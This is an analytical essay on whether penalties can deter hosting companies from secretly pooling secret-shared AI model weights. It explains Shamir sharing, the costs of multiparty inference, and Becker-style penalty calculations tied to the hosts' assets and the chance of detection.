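# Deterring leaks of secret-shared model weights when detection is unlikely

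## How weights are split among hosts, and why collusion leaves no trace

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the full set and enough hardware can run the model. Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for splitting the weights into pieces, called shares, so that a developer can spread a model over several hosts (companies or other parties that each store a share and compute with it) without giving any of them a usable copy. Hosts can recover the weights if they combine enough shares, but any smaller number reveals nothing, so the protection depends on the hosts keeping their shares apart. Hosts that secretly combine them will usually escape notice, which raises the question of whether the threat of a penalty can deter them.

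*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that securing weights prevents misuse of the model and protects intellectual property. Someone with a stolen copy can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. Weights are also expensive to train and embody proprietary data, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) points out. Developers have usually either kept weights on servers that customers reach through an interface or published them, and *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) starts from these two options.

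Weights kept on a server are still exposed to whoever owns the server. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are laid out in accelerator memory, a developer that rents cloud machines controls a virtual machine but not the accelerators, the links between them or the neighbouring computers. Someone with access to that hardware can reach the weights without breaking into any trusted software. Cloud companies sell a partial remedy called confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program from the machine's operator. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the sellers. *CloakLM* argues that a single component outside the isolated zone undermines the protection, and that the hardware restricts access to accelerator memory but does not encrypt its contents while the model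 runs. With secret sharing, no single host has readable weights in its memory.

### Splitting one weight

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so a developer with a weight of 0.42 multiplies it by 100 and records 42. The arithmetic is done modulo 100, so only the last two digits of any result count. To split 42 among three hosts, the developer draws two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 17 and 88, and picks the third so that all three sum to 42. The third is 42 − 17 − 88 = −63, which is 37 modulo 100. Together, the shares add up to 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, whose last two digits are 42. The hosts with 17 and 88 can add their shares to get 105, or 5 modulo 100, but they can't work out the weight from this. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 99, so the recorded weight could be too.

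Cryptographers call this additive sharing, which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines as splitting a secret into shares that sum to it. Working systems use a far larger modulus, often 2^64, and draw fresh random numbers for every weight. The method needs every host, so if one goes bankrupt or loses a disk, nobody can use the model.

Adi Shamir's scheme of 1979 removes that weakness. The developer chooses a threshold t, and any t of the n hosts can then rebuild the secret. For each weight w the developer draws random coefficients and forms the polynomial

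P(x) = w + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹,

and host number i receives the value P(i). The weight is the constant term, the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Since t points determine a curve of degree t − 1, any t hosts can find that crossing.

With a threshold of two the curve is a straight line. Let the weight again be 42, let the random slope be 15, and work modulo 101, because the method needs a prime number. The line 42 + 15x gives host 1 the value 57, host 2 the value 72 and host 3 the value 87. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to zero:

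| Hosts that pool their shares | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 × 57 − 72 | 42 |
| 1 and 3 | (3 × 57 − 87) ÷ 2 | 42 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 × 72 − 2 × 87 | 42 |

On its own, host 1 knows only that the line passes through 57 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each possible weight from 0 to 100, and the developer chose the slope at random, so host 1 has no reason to favour any weight. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, state the general guarantee that any t shareholders can recover the secret, while any t − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

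In a secret-sharing scheme, each host has a share of every weight but can't read any of the weights. A host's shares take up as much space as the model. At 64 bits a share, one host's shares of a trillion-parameter model take up about 8 terabytes. By contrast, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each participant runs a consecutive block of layers and can read its own block.

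### Running a model on shares

Multiparty computation (MPC) methods let several parties compute a result from private inputs without showing them to one another. To run a model this way, the user's software splits the prompt into shares as well. Adding two shared numbers is easy, since each host adds its own shares and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying requires values prepared in advance. In the method *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes, these are shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. To multiply x by y, the hosts reveal only x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are. Each host then computes its share of the answer from the identity xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b). For comparisons and other nonlinear steps, the hosts must convert their shares into shares of single bits and exchange many more messages. At the end, the user collects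 and combines the output shares. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) runs BERT, a small language model, this way on three servers without revealing the weights or the input to any of them, as long as all three follow the protocol.

All this messaging makes MPC slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems that run language models and related models under MPC or encryption. The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and the maximum has not increased since. Production models have passed a trillion parameters, about 77 times as many. Two larger models have been run with protection, but one, with 16.4 billion parameters, uses only about 2.8 billion for each token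 (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step), and the other, with 70 billion, was only partially encrypted.

The 7-billion result of 2023 comes closest to a panel of hosts. In it Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Puma*, had three parties jointly run LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, and needed just under five minutes for one token. From published timings Das and colleagues projected the cost of a token for larger models:

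| System and arrangement | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a helper, excluding preparation | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. At PUMA's projected rate, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. SIGMA looks far better only because its figure omits about 1.4 terabytes of key material for each 70-billion-parameter run, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. These projections extrapolate to models 5 and 31 times the size of the largest one measured, and a better protocol could overturn them, but the gap with unprotected models is too wide for a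 modest error to close.

There are no known reports of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) serving a model from secret-shared weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which the provider runs the whole model and exposes only an interface. A developer could split weights just for storage with little overhead, but running the model would then require reassembling them, which would put a full copy in one place. Deterring hosts is therefore a prospective problem. Serving from secret-shared weights works for small models, and developers might adopt it for large ones if the overhead falls.

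### What collusion looks like from outside

Every scheme of this kind assumes that fewer than t hosts work together, which cryptographers call the non-collusion assumption. Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) argue in *More is Merrier* that all of MPC relies on this assumption and that it is fragile, since servers can collude over channels that nobody else observes. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 protect only against parties that follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, and four protect against parties that break the rules by sending false messages. Even protocols that protect against false messages cannot keep the weights from t hosts that pool their shares. Efficiency gives designers a reason to rely more on non-collusion, because a helper that everyone trusts not to collude makes the nonlinear steps more efficient.

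The hosts can easily collude by copying their share files to one machine and applying the calculation in the table above to each weight. Copying a share does not alter it, so the hosts can go on answering queries with the same messages and outputs as before. Dziembowski and colleagues conclude that the dealer, here the developer, cannot tell that collusion took place unless it can observe the channel between the hosts.

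Hosts can collude without showing one another their shares. Dziembowski and colleagues describe an attack in which colluders feed their shares into their own MPC protocol and extract only the result they want. Hosts of a split model would already have the software for this, since they use it to run the model on shares. They could answer an outside buyer's queries without ever assembling a complete copy of the weights. At present speeds, the buyer would wait minutes or hours for each token, so colluding hosts have good reason to rebuild the weights instead and run the model at full speed.

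The rebuilt weights don't show which hosts combined their shares. Each pair of hosts in the table recovers 42, the developer's original number. In a scheme where any three of five hosts suffice, ten different trios could have produced the leaked file, and each host belongs to six of them. A threshold equal to the number of hosts narrows the possibilities because every share must have been used, but an intruder may have stolen one or more of them. A single company that secretly controls t hosts is an even harder case. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude it from their scheme because such a company knows the secret and has no accomplice who could give it away.

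### From an escaped copy to a penalty

An unauthorized copy of the model may not have come from the hosts. The developer had the unsplit weights when it trained the model, and probably still has them. According to Google DeepMind's paper, building a large model involves many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights, any of whom could steal them or let an intruder in. A rival can also imitate the model by training another one on its outputs, without access to the weights.

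If the suspect weights exactly match the developer's, the model is not an imitation, because training on another model's outputs produces different weights. The weights could still have been stolen from the developer, so a host accused of collusion can point to the developer's staff. If the threshold is below n, it can also point to the other hosts. Often the developer will not have the suspect weights to compare. If the new owner offers the model only through an interface, the developer can study only its behaviour, and imitation remains a possible explanation.

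Before a colluding host pays anything, four things have to happen:

- The developer notices the leak. A buyer who runs the copy on private machines for internal work may never give it cause to look.
- The developer attributes the leak to particular hosts, which means excluding theft and imitation and then picking the right group of t.
- The developer proves the case to a court or another judge. Gong and colleagues assume that any host could fabricate a record of the colluders' conversation, so the others can deny that it took place. Nor does a host's share prove much in the developer's hands, since the developer created all the shares and could frame an innocent host.
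- Somebody collects the penalty. Dziembowski and colleagues have the hosts place a deposit in advance with a program on a blockchain, which confiscates the money once it receives valid proof. Without a deposit, collection depends on what the host owns and where a court can reach it.

The penalty probability p is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each of the four steps has a 50 percent chance, p is 1/16, or about 6 percent. One unlikely step is enough to make p tiny. If the developer notices only one leak in a hundred, p cannot exceed 1 percent, even if every other step is certain to succeed. A host that cares only about its average profit will then leak unless the penalty is at least a hundred times its gain.

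## Becker's model and the size of the penalty

The rule that ties the penalty to a host's gain and its chance of having to pay comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the original paper, Becker says that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to that person, weighted by how likely they are. On this view, differences in benefits and costs are enough to explain why one person offends and another does not, without assuming that offenders have unusual motives.

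### The host's decision

Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Here p is the probability of punishment, Y is the offender's income including the proceeds of the offense, and f is the punishment expressed in money. The function U gives the value the offender places on each level of income. A prison sentence is included in f as the amount of money that would be equally bad for the offender to lose. Raising p makes punishment more likely and raising f makes it more severe, so either change lowers the expected utility of offending.

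Becker adds up everyone's decisions to get the supply of offences, O = O(p, f, u), which falls as the probability of conviction p or the punishment f rises. The term u covers all other influences, such as what a person could earn legally. A host can leak its share and go on hosting, so its ordinary fees deter it only if it would lose them when caught, in which case the lost fees count as part of f.

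A risk-neutral host cares only about its average profit, so money can stand in for utility. Let W be what the host is worth if it doesn't leak, and g its gain from leaking. Its average wealth after a leak is

p(W + g − f) + (1 − p)(W + g) = W + g − pf.

Leaking has a positive expected return if g is greater than pf. The break-even penalty is therefore g/p, and any larger penalty makes the expected return negative.

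If a caught host must also hand over its gain, it ends up with W − f, while a host that is not caught ends up with W + g. The break-even penalty is then g(1 − p)/p, or g/p − g, which is g less than without forfeiture. Forfeiture halves the required penalty when the chance of punishment is 50 percent, but reduces it by only 1 percent when the chance is 1 percent.

### Why a larger penalty looks cheaper than better detection

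Becker wanted to know which combination of p and f would cost society least. He adds up three losses:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

D is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, C is the cost of catching and convicting people, and the last term is the cost of punishment. For a fine, b is about zero, because the money passes from one party to another. For prison it is greater than one, since other people bear costs on top of the prisoner's own.

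Raising the probability of detection, p, requires police, judges and equipment, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection. An authority can raise the fine to $10,000 and let the chance fall to 10 percent. The expected fine is still $1,000, so risk-neutral offenders behave as before, and the authority saves money on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, conclude from the same argument that an authority that can choose both p and the fine should set the fine equal to the offender's entire wealth.

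A developer is also tempted to raise the penalty instead of the probability of detection, p, because doubling the penalty only requires changing the amount in the hosting contract, while doubling p may require better monitoring and more investigators.

Becker noticed that this may not work, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. Suppose a developer doubles its penalty from $200 billion to $400 billion, and the judge becomes half as likely to find against the host. The average penalty stays the same, so the developer gains nothing from the increase.

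Becker also examines the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. He accepts it where the probability of conviction, p, is fixed and the authority can choose only the size of the punishment, f. Where the authority can change both, he finds that a more harmful offence often justifies raising both. A developer with no means of tracing leaks can change only the penalty, so Bentham's rule applies.

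### Should the penalty depend on gain or harm?

Economists often recommend a different formula, h/p, where h is the harm to the victim and p is the chance of detection. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and is detected 25 percent of the time, Polinsky and Shavell put the best fine at $4,000. The offender then expects to pay $1,000 on average and will go ahead only if it gains more than that. By the same reasoning, they argue that if transporting a pollutant to a waste site would cost a firm more than the damage from releasing it, society is better off when the firm pollutes and pays.

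The formula is therefore designed to allow some offences. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises Becker as claiming that there is an optimal amount of crime and that criminal law should secure compensation for harm. A developer that has split its weights among hosts wants no leaks at all, even from hosts that would pay for the damage.

Becker's framework allows for this aim. He concludes that penalties should be high enough to eliminate an offence if every instance does more harm than the offender gains and enforcement costs nothing. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a society that gives no weight to offenders' gains would want more deterrence, and possibly complete deterrence. In *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law*, Hylton (2005) contrasts Becker's penalties, which make offenders bear the social cost, with those of the judge and legal scholar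 Richard Posner, which deter offences completely. In Hylton's model, the choice depends partly on whether transacting over a right costs less than enforcing it. A buyer who values model weights highly can ask the developer for a licence. If the developer refuses, it usually does not want the buyer to have them, so there is little case for tolerating a leak to the same buyer.

For an act that should never happen, the smallest adequate penalty is just above g/p. A harm-based penalty, h/p, may be far larger. If a leak did $50 billion of harm and earned each host $1 billion, and p were 0.5 percent, g/p would be $200 billion and h/p would be $10 trillion. A penalty just above $200 billion would deter a risk-neutral host, so the additional $9.8 trillion would add no deterrence.

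This holds only if the developer knows g. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) consider someone who gains $1,000 from a harmful act when the court estimates the gain at $950. If punishment is certain and the penalty equals the estimate, the person still gains $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm would deter the act even if the court had misjudged the harm considerably.

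They also calculated the effect for a million people whose gains and harms were spread evenly and independently from $1 to $100. The calculation assumed a rule that penalises an act only when the court estimates that its harm exceeds its gain. When the court's estimates were off by at most $1, social welfare fell 32 percent below the ideal under gain-based penalties and less than 1 percent under harm-based ones. Gain-based penalties did so much worse because even a tiny underestimate of the gain lets a very harmful act go ahead.

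A developer can avoid most of this problem by calculating g/p from the highest gain it considers plausible and then adding a margin. Setting the penalty too high does little damage as long as honest hosts are safe from it. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) points out that if people who comply can be sure of paying nothing, a penalty could in theory rise to infinity without deterring anyone from acceptable conduct. Harm is still useful for setting the margin, because a leak that could do $50 billion of damage justifies a wider margin than one that could do $50 million.

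### Five hosts and a $3 billion offer

Suppose a developer has split a model among five hosts, any three of which can rebuild it. A buyer offers $3 billion for the weights, and three hosts would divide the money equally, so g is $1 billion per host. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic. The penalties below are also per host.

| Chance of paying the penalty (p) | Break-even penalty (g/p) | If the host also forfeits its gain |
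|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $99 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $999 billion |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $9.999 trillion |

Each tenfold fall in p multiplies the penalty by ten, and the larger sums soon exceed what a host could pay.

The size of g is uncertain, but a well-funded buyer could plausibly offer billions for a leading model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a sense of scale when it published its finances in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, adds that this figure covers the first half of 2026, when the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. An offer of $3 billion would equal about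 a third of that spending, or between three and four weeks of revenue at the rate of April to June, when the company took in $11.6 billion.

None of these figures is a market price for weights:

- **Revenue** pays for a working service. Someone who buys leaked weights gets no customers along with them, has to supply the chips, and can't advertise openly where the model came from. The copy also loses value as the developer releases better models.
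- **Computing costs** cover both training models and running them for customers. Even a separate figure for training would show what the developer spent, which may differ greatly from what a buyer would offer. A rival able to train an equally good model would not pay more than that would cost. A buyer with no access to enough chips might.
- **The net loss** is mostly an accounting effect. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments.
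- **The value of the company** includes its staff, contracts and future models. Reports put Anthropic's value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which likewise relates mostly to models it has yet to train or serve.

There is no open market in stolen frontier weights to settle the question, but the penalty is proportional to g, so the table is easy to adjust. If the buyer offered $30 million in total, every penalty would be a hundredth of the one shown. A p of 0.01 percent would still require a penalty of $100 billion.

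The threshold also affects g. If a buyer will pay at most V and must split it equally among t hosts, each host receives V/t, and the break-even penalty becomes V/(tp). When p is 0.5 percent, a $3 billion offer split among three hosts requires a penalty of $200 billion per host. If the model needed all five hosts, each would receive $600 million and the penalty would fall to $120 billion, but the system would be less reliable.

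Copying weights costs almost nothing, so hosts could also sell to a second buyer and double g. But each sale gives the developer another chance to notice the leak, so p would probably rise too.

### The four parts of p

Multiplying the chances of the four steps to a penalty gives p. Craswell makes a similar division for lawsuits, into the chances of detection, litigation and conviction and the likely size of the award. Suppose the chances are 0.2 for noticing, 0.1 for attribution, 0.5 for proof and 0.5 for collection. Then

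p = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or 0.5 percent. With g at $1 billion the break-even penalty is $200 billion. These chances are again assumptions, and a later section looks at measured detection rates.

Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles p and halves the penalty to $100 billion. The less likely steps have more room for improvement, because a probability of 0.1 can increase tenfold, while one of 0.5 can at most double.

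| Change to the example | p | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | $200 billion |
| Proof rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6% | $167 billion |
| Attribution rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% | $100 billion |
| Proof and collection become certain | 2% | $50 billion |
| Noticing becomes certain | 2.5% | $40 billion |
| Attribution becomes certain | 5% | $20 billion |

Raising the probability of attribution by ten percentage points reduces the required penalty much more than raising the probability of proof by the same amount. If proof in court and payment were both certain, the penalty would fall by three quarters but would still be fifty times the gain. In this example, a developer who can fund only one improvement should look first at attribution, unless improving it costs far more than improving the others.

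The chances also depend on the kind of leak. Craswell notes that in most legal systems, serious violations are more likely to be punished than marginal ones. With weights, however, a very harmful leak may be among the hardest to notice. A host that posts the model publicly will attract attention, but one that sells it to a single buyer for private use may not. If such a sale reduced the chance of noticing from 0.2 to 0.02, p would fall to 0.05 percent and the required penalty would rise to $2 trillion. Since hosts can choose their buyer, the developer should base its penalty on the sale least likely to be noticed, rather than on an average over all leaks, which would give too low a figure.

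### Penalties that fall on innocent hosts

The calculation so far assumes that a host which refuses to leak is never penalized. Polinsky and Shavell show in their 1998 essay that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, just as letting the guilty escape does, because deterrence depends on how much offending raises the expected penalty.

If a host expects three others to leak whether or not it joins them, the break-even penalty is g/(p − q), where g is its gain from leaking, p is its chance of being penalized if it joins, and q is its chance of being wrongly penalized if it refuses. With a gain of $1 billion and p at 0.5 percent, raising q from zero to 0.1 percent increases the required penalty from $200 billion to $250 billion.

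A developer that cannot tell which three hosts leaked might penalise all five. For a host that expects the leak to happen whether or not it takes part, q would then equal p, so no penalty, however large, would give it a reason to refuse. Penalising all five would still deter a host whose refusal would stop the leak.

Errors also make large penalties expensive for honest hosts. With a $250 billion penalty and a q of 0.1 percent, a host that took no part in a leak by the others would face an average loss of $250 million. Companies would want payment for accepting that risk, or would decline to become hosts. Craswell's point that very high penalties are harmless therefore depends on accurate attribution.

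### Delay

A host receives its gain at once but may not pay the penalty for years. The delay makes the penalty matter less, because the host can invest the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a sum due in five years is worth its face value divided by 1.1⁵ (about 1.61). The penalty in the example therefore has to be about $322 billion to equal $200 billion paid today. A one-year delay would require $220 billion, and a ten-year delay about $519 billion.

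Charging interest from the date of the leak would cancel this effect if the interest rate matched the host's discount rate. A host short of cash may discount the future at much more than 10 percent, and for that host the penalty would still be too small. Delay may also reduce p, since it gives a host more time to close down or move its assets before anyone collects the penalty. The collection factor should include that loss, which is in addition to the discount.

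### Hosts that dislike or enjoy risk

The formula g/p applies only to risk-neutral hosts. A risk-averse host minds a small chance of an enormous loss more than a certain loss equal to its average, so a penalty smaller than g/p will deter it. A risk-seeking host minds the gamble less than the certain loss and needs a penalty larger than g/p.

Suppose a host worth $300 billion could gain $1 billion, with p at 0.5 percent. A common way to represent risk aversion is to let utility be the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half its wealth hurts the host equally whether it is rich or poor. Becker's formula then gives a break-even penalty of about $146 billion, compared with $200 billion for a risk-neutral host.

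Now suppose the host likes risk, with utility equal to the square of its wealth. It would leak even if the penalty took everything it owned, because that penalty would deter it only if p were above about 0.66 percent.

Whether a developer should try to raise the probability of conviction (p) or the punishment (f) also depends on potential leakers' attitudes to risk. Becker shows that raising p by a given percentage deters a risk-neutral offender as much as raising f by the same percentage. A risk-averse offender responds more to the increase in f, and a risk-seeking one to the increase in p. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment. Becker infers that, if so, offenders must be risk-seeking in the relevant range.

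A hosting company's attitude to risk is hard to predict. Shareholders who own small stakes in many companies may want each one to judge risks by their average outcome. A manager whose career would end with the company has reason to be more cautious. A company close to failure may gamble because it has little left to lose. The developer probably can't observe these attitudes, so it would be unwise to set a lower penalty on the assumption that the company is risk-averse.

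### Hosts' beliefs about p

A host's decision depends on what it believes its chance of being caught is, a point Craswell makes about firms. If the true p is 0.5 percent but a host believes it is 0.1 percent, the host will expect a $200 billion penalty to cost it only $200 million on average, and it will leak for $1 billion. The developer would need a $1 trillion penalty to deter it. If the host believed p was 1 percent, $100 billion would be enough.

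In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell also allow for mistakes about the size of the penalty, so deterrence depends on the perceived probability multiplied by the perceived fine. They suggest that people may be unable to tell very small chances apart and may treat anything below 1 percent as 1 percent. Hosts that did this would be easier to deter than the formula implies, but they would not respond if the developer raised p from 0.5 to 1 percent. Hosts that rounded small chances down to zero would ignore a penalty of any size.

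People can also be slow to notice a change in the chance of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an authority that raises the chance of enforcement from 10 to 15 percent when people take at least a year to understand the change. The authority pays for the improvement at once but gets little extra deterrence until they do. A developer that installs better tracing therefore has a reason to make sure its hosts know about it, though it may prefer to stay silent if it suspects that they already overestimate its abilities.

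Usually the developer won't know what its hosts believe. Asking is of little use, because a host that plans to leak has a motive to claim that it expects to be caught, so that the developer sees no need for a larger penalty. Suppose the five hosts in the example hold the following beliefs, and the developer sets a penalty of $200 billion:

| Host | Believed p | Average penalty the host expects |
|---|---|---|
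| A | 0.05% | $100 million |
| B | 0.1% | $200 million |
| C | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| D | 1% | $2 billion |
| E | 2% | $4 billion |

A penalty based on the average belief of 0.73 percent would be about $137 billion. At that level A, B and C would all accept $1 billion, and three hosts are enough to rebuild the model. C would refuse if the penalty were slightly above $200 billion. A and B would still accept, but they can't recover the weights by themselves. If every host receives the same payment, the developer therefore has to deter the host with the third-lowest belief.

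A buyer who suspects that the hosts' beliefs differ can get around this by dividing the money unequally. With the penalty at $200 billion, A would join for a little over $100 million, B for a little over $200 million and C for a little over $1 billion. The buyer could recruit all three for about $1.3 billion, less than half of the $3 billion it was prepared to spend. The three lowest beliefs add up to 0.65 percent, so the penalty has to exceed about $462 billion ($3 billion divided by 0.65 percent) before recruiting all three costs more than $3 billion. A developer that can only guess at these beliefs has to allow for the three most confident hosts it might plausibly have.

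## Why penalties cannot grow without limit

The penalties calculated so far run from $200 billion upwards, but a host can lose only what it has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 behaves the same way whether an accident would make them liable for $30,000 or $100,000. In Shavell's business example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would pay for only a small part of them.

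Economists have often treated a defendant's inability to pay as the same problem as escaping detection. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two, since a defendant may disappear before anyone catches it, or may be caught but have too little money to pay. A host that leaks weights can benefit from both, so penalties can deter it only if the probability of detection, p, stays above some minimum.

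### The lowest workable p

Let W be the most that a host can lose. If the penalty f is larger than W, the host loses W and no more, so a risk-neutral host leaks whenever

g > p × min(f, W).

Raising the fine f deters the host more until f reaches W, the most the host can pay, and has no effect after that. If leaks are detected with probability p, the largest average loss that any fine can impose is pW. Fines can therefore deter the host only if pW is greater than g, the host's gain from leaking, which means p must be above g/W.

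Fireworks AI customises AI models and runs them for other businesses. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026). If a host of that size could gain $1 billion from a leak, p would have to be at least 1/17.5, or about 5.7 percent, to deter it. The 0.5 percent in the earlier example is about eleven times too low. At 0.5 percent, the threat of losing the entire company would deter a leak only if the host stood to gain at most $87.5 million.

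This assumes that the host keeps its gain even if it loses everything else. If the gain is money that a court can reach, the sum at stake is the party's assets plus the gain, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The lowest workable p is then g/(W + g), or 5.4 percent for Fireworks. The company's value may also have risen since July. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that in November the company was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, which would lower the figure to between 2.5 and 3.3 percent.

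A valuation overstates what a developer could collect, because it takes the price investors paid for a small part of the company and scales it up to the whole. The July round raised about $1.5 billion in cash, and SV Daily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026) puts annualised revenue at just over $1 billion, from which the company has to pay for staff and computing. Most of the $17.5 billion reflects future profits that investors expect, which would shrink if customers learned that the company had leaked a model. The owners can still lose more than the developer collects, because a penalty that bankrupts the company also makes their shares worthless. But they can protect themselves by taking money out beforehand, so 5.7 percent is a favourable estimate for the developer.

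A hyperscale cloud company, one of the few that run data centres around the world, has far more to lose. Microsoft's shares were worth $3.72 trillion on 20 November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation*. Its shareholders' equity, the recorded value of its assets minus its debts, was $414 billion, according to OpenCapital's *Microsoft Balance Sheet Statement*, which is based on a filing from April. Microsoft (2026) reported $89.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. Much of its other wealth would be hard to turn into cash. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* lists $261 billion of property and equipment and $120 billion of goodwill, an accounting entry for the amount it paid for acquisitions above the value of their identifiable assets.

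The table gives the lowest workable p for each of these amounts, both for the $1 billion gain and for a gain of $10 million, which is what each host would earn if the buyer offered only $30 million in total.

| Most the host can lose | Amount | Lowest p, gain of $1 billion | Lowest p, gain of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from Fireworks' July round | $1.5 billion | 66% | 0.66% |
| Fireworks' valuation | $17.5 billion | 5.7% | 0.057% |
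| Microsoft's cash and short-term investments | $89.5 billion | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| Microsoft's shareholders' equity | $414 billion | 0.24% | 0.0024% |
| Microsoft's market value | $3.72 trillion | 0.027% | 0.00027% |

For a gain of $1 billion, the required penalty is $200 billion when p is 0.5 percent, which Microsoft's equity would cover but its cash would not. When p is 0.01 percent, the required penalty is $10 trillion, nearly twice the value of Apple, which CNA ranks as the most valuable American company at $5.08 trillion. If p were below about 0.02 percent, no fine could deter any American company, because the required penalty would exceed even Apple's value.

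A buyer will look for the hosts with the least to lose. If the penalty takes everything a host owns, the buyer has to pay each risk-neutral host slightly more than p times its assets. Suppose three of the five hosts are the size of Fireworks and the other two are the size of Microsoft. A buyer with $3 billion can recruit the three small hosts unless p is above 5.7 percent. If only two hosts are small, every group of three includes at least one the size of Microsoft. The group with the least to lose then has $3.755 trillion in assets, so a p of 0.08 percent raises the cost of the leak above $3 billion. A developer should therefore use fewer than t small hosts. It then has to choose the rest from a short list of very large companies, and one of them, Google's parent Alphabet, owns a rival developer that might want the weights for itself.

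### Putting more assets at stake

Shavell considers excluding parties whose assets are below some minimum, which would be $200 billion in the running example. He objects that such a rule also excludes parties who ought to take part. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but causes only $100,000 on average, because accidents are rare. A $2 million minimum would shut out firms that were willing to pay the $100,000. Similarly, a $200 billion minimum would exclude Fireworks and any other host of its size, however honest, but secret sharing needs several hosts that are independent of one another.

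A rich company can also put its assets out of reach by signing the hosting contract through a subsidiary that owns little more than its servers. For such arrangements, Shavell proposes extending liability to others who can control the party that does the harm, such as a parent company. A developer can do this by refusing to sign unless the parent guarantees the penalty.

Compulsory insurance, another of Shavell's remedies, suits accidents better than leaks. An insurer that can observe a factory's precautions can reward care by charging careful factories less. A host that leaks does so on purpose and in secret, so the insurer has little to observe. If the policy paid the penalty, the host would have less to lose by leaking. Shavell adds that insurance contracts may be void if they cover conduct against public policy. A deposit makes collecting the penalty much more certain, but it can't exceed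 what the host can raise.

### When every breach carries the maximum penalty

Suppose a hosting contract requires a host to forfeit everything for any breach. A host that has stored its share on an unapproved backup machine could already lose everything, so selling the share can't increase the penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to commit a lesser offence instead of a greater one marginal deterrence, and it disappears when both carry the same expected punishment.

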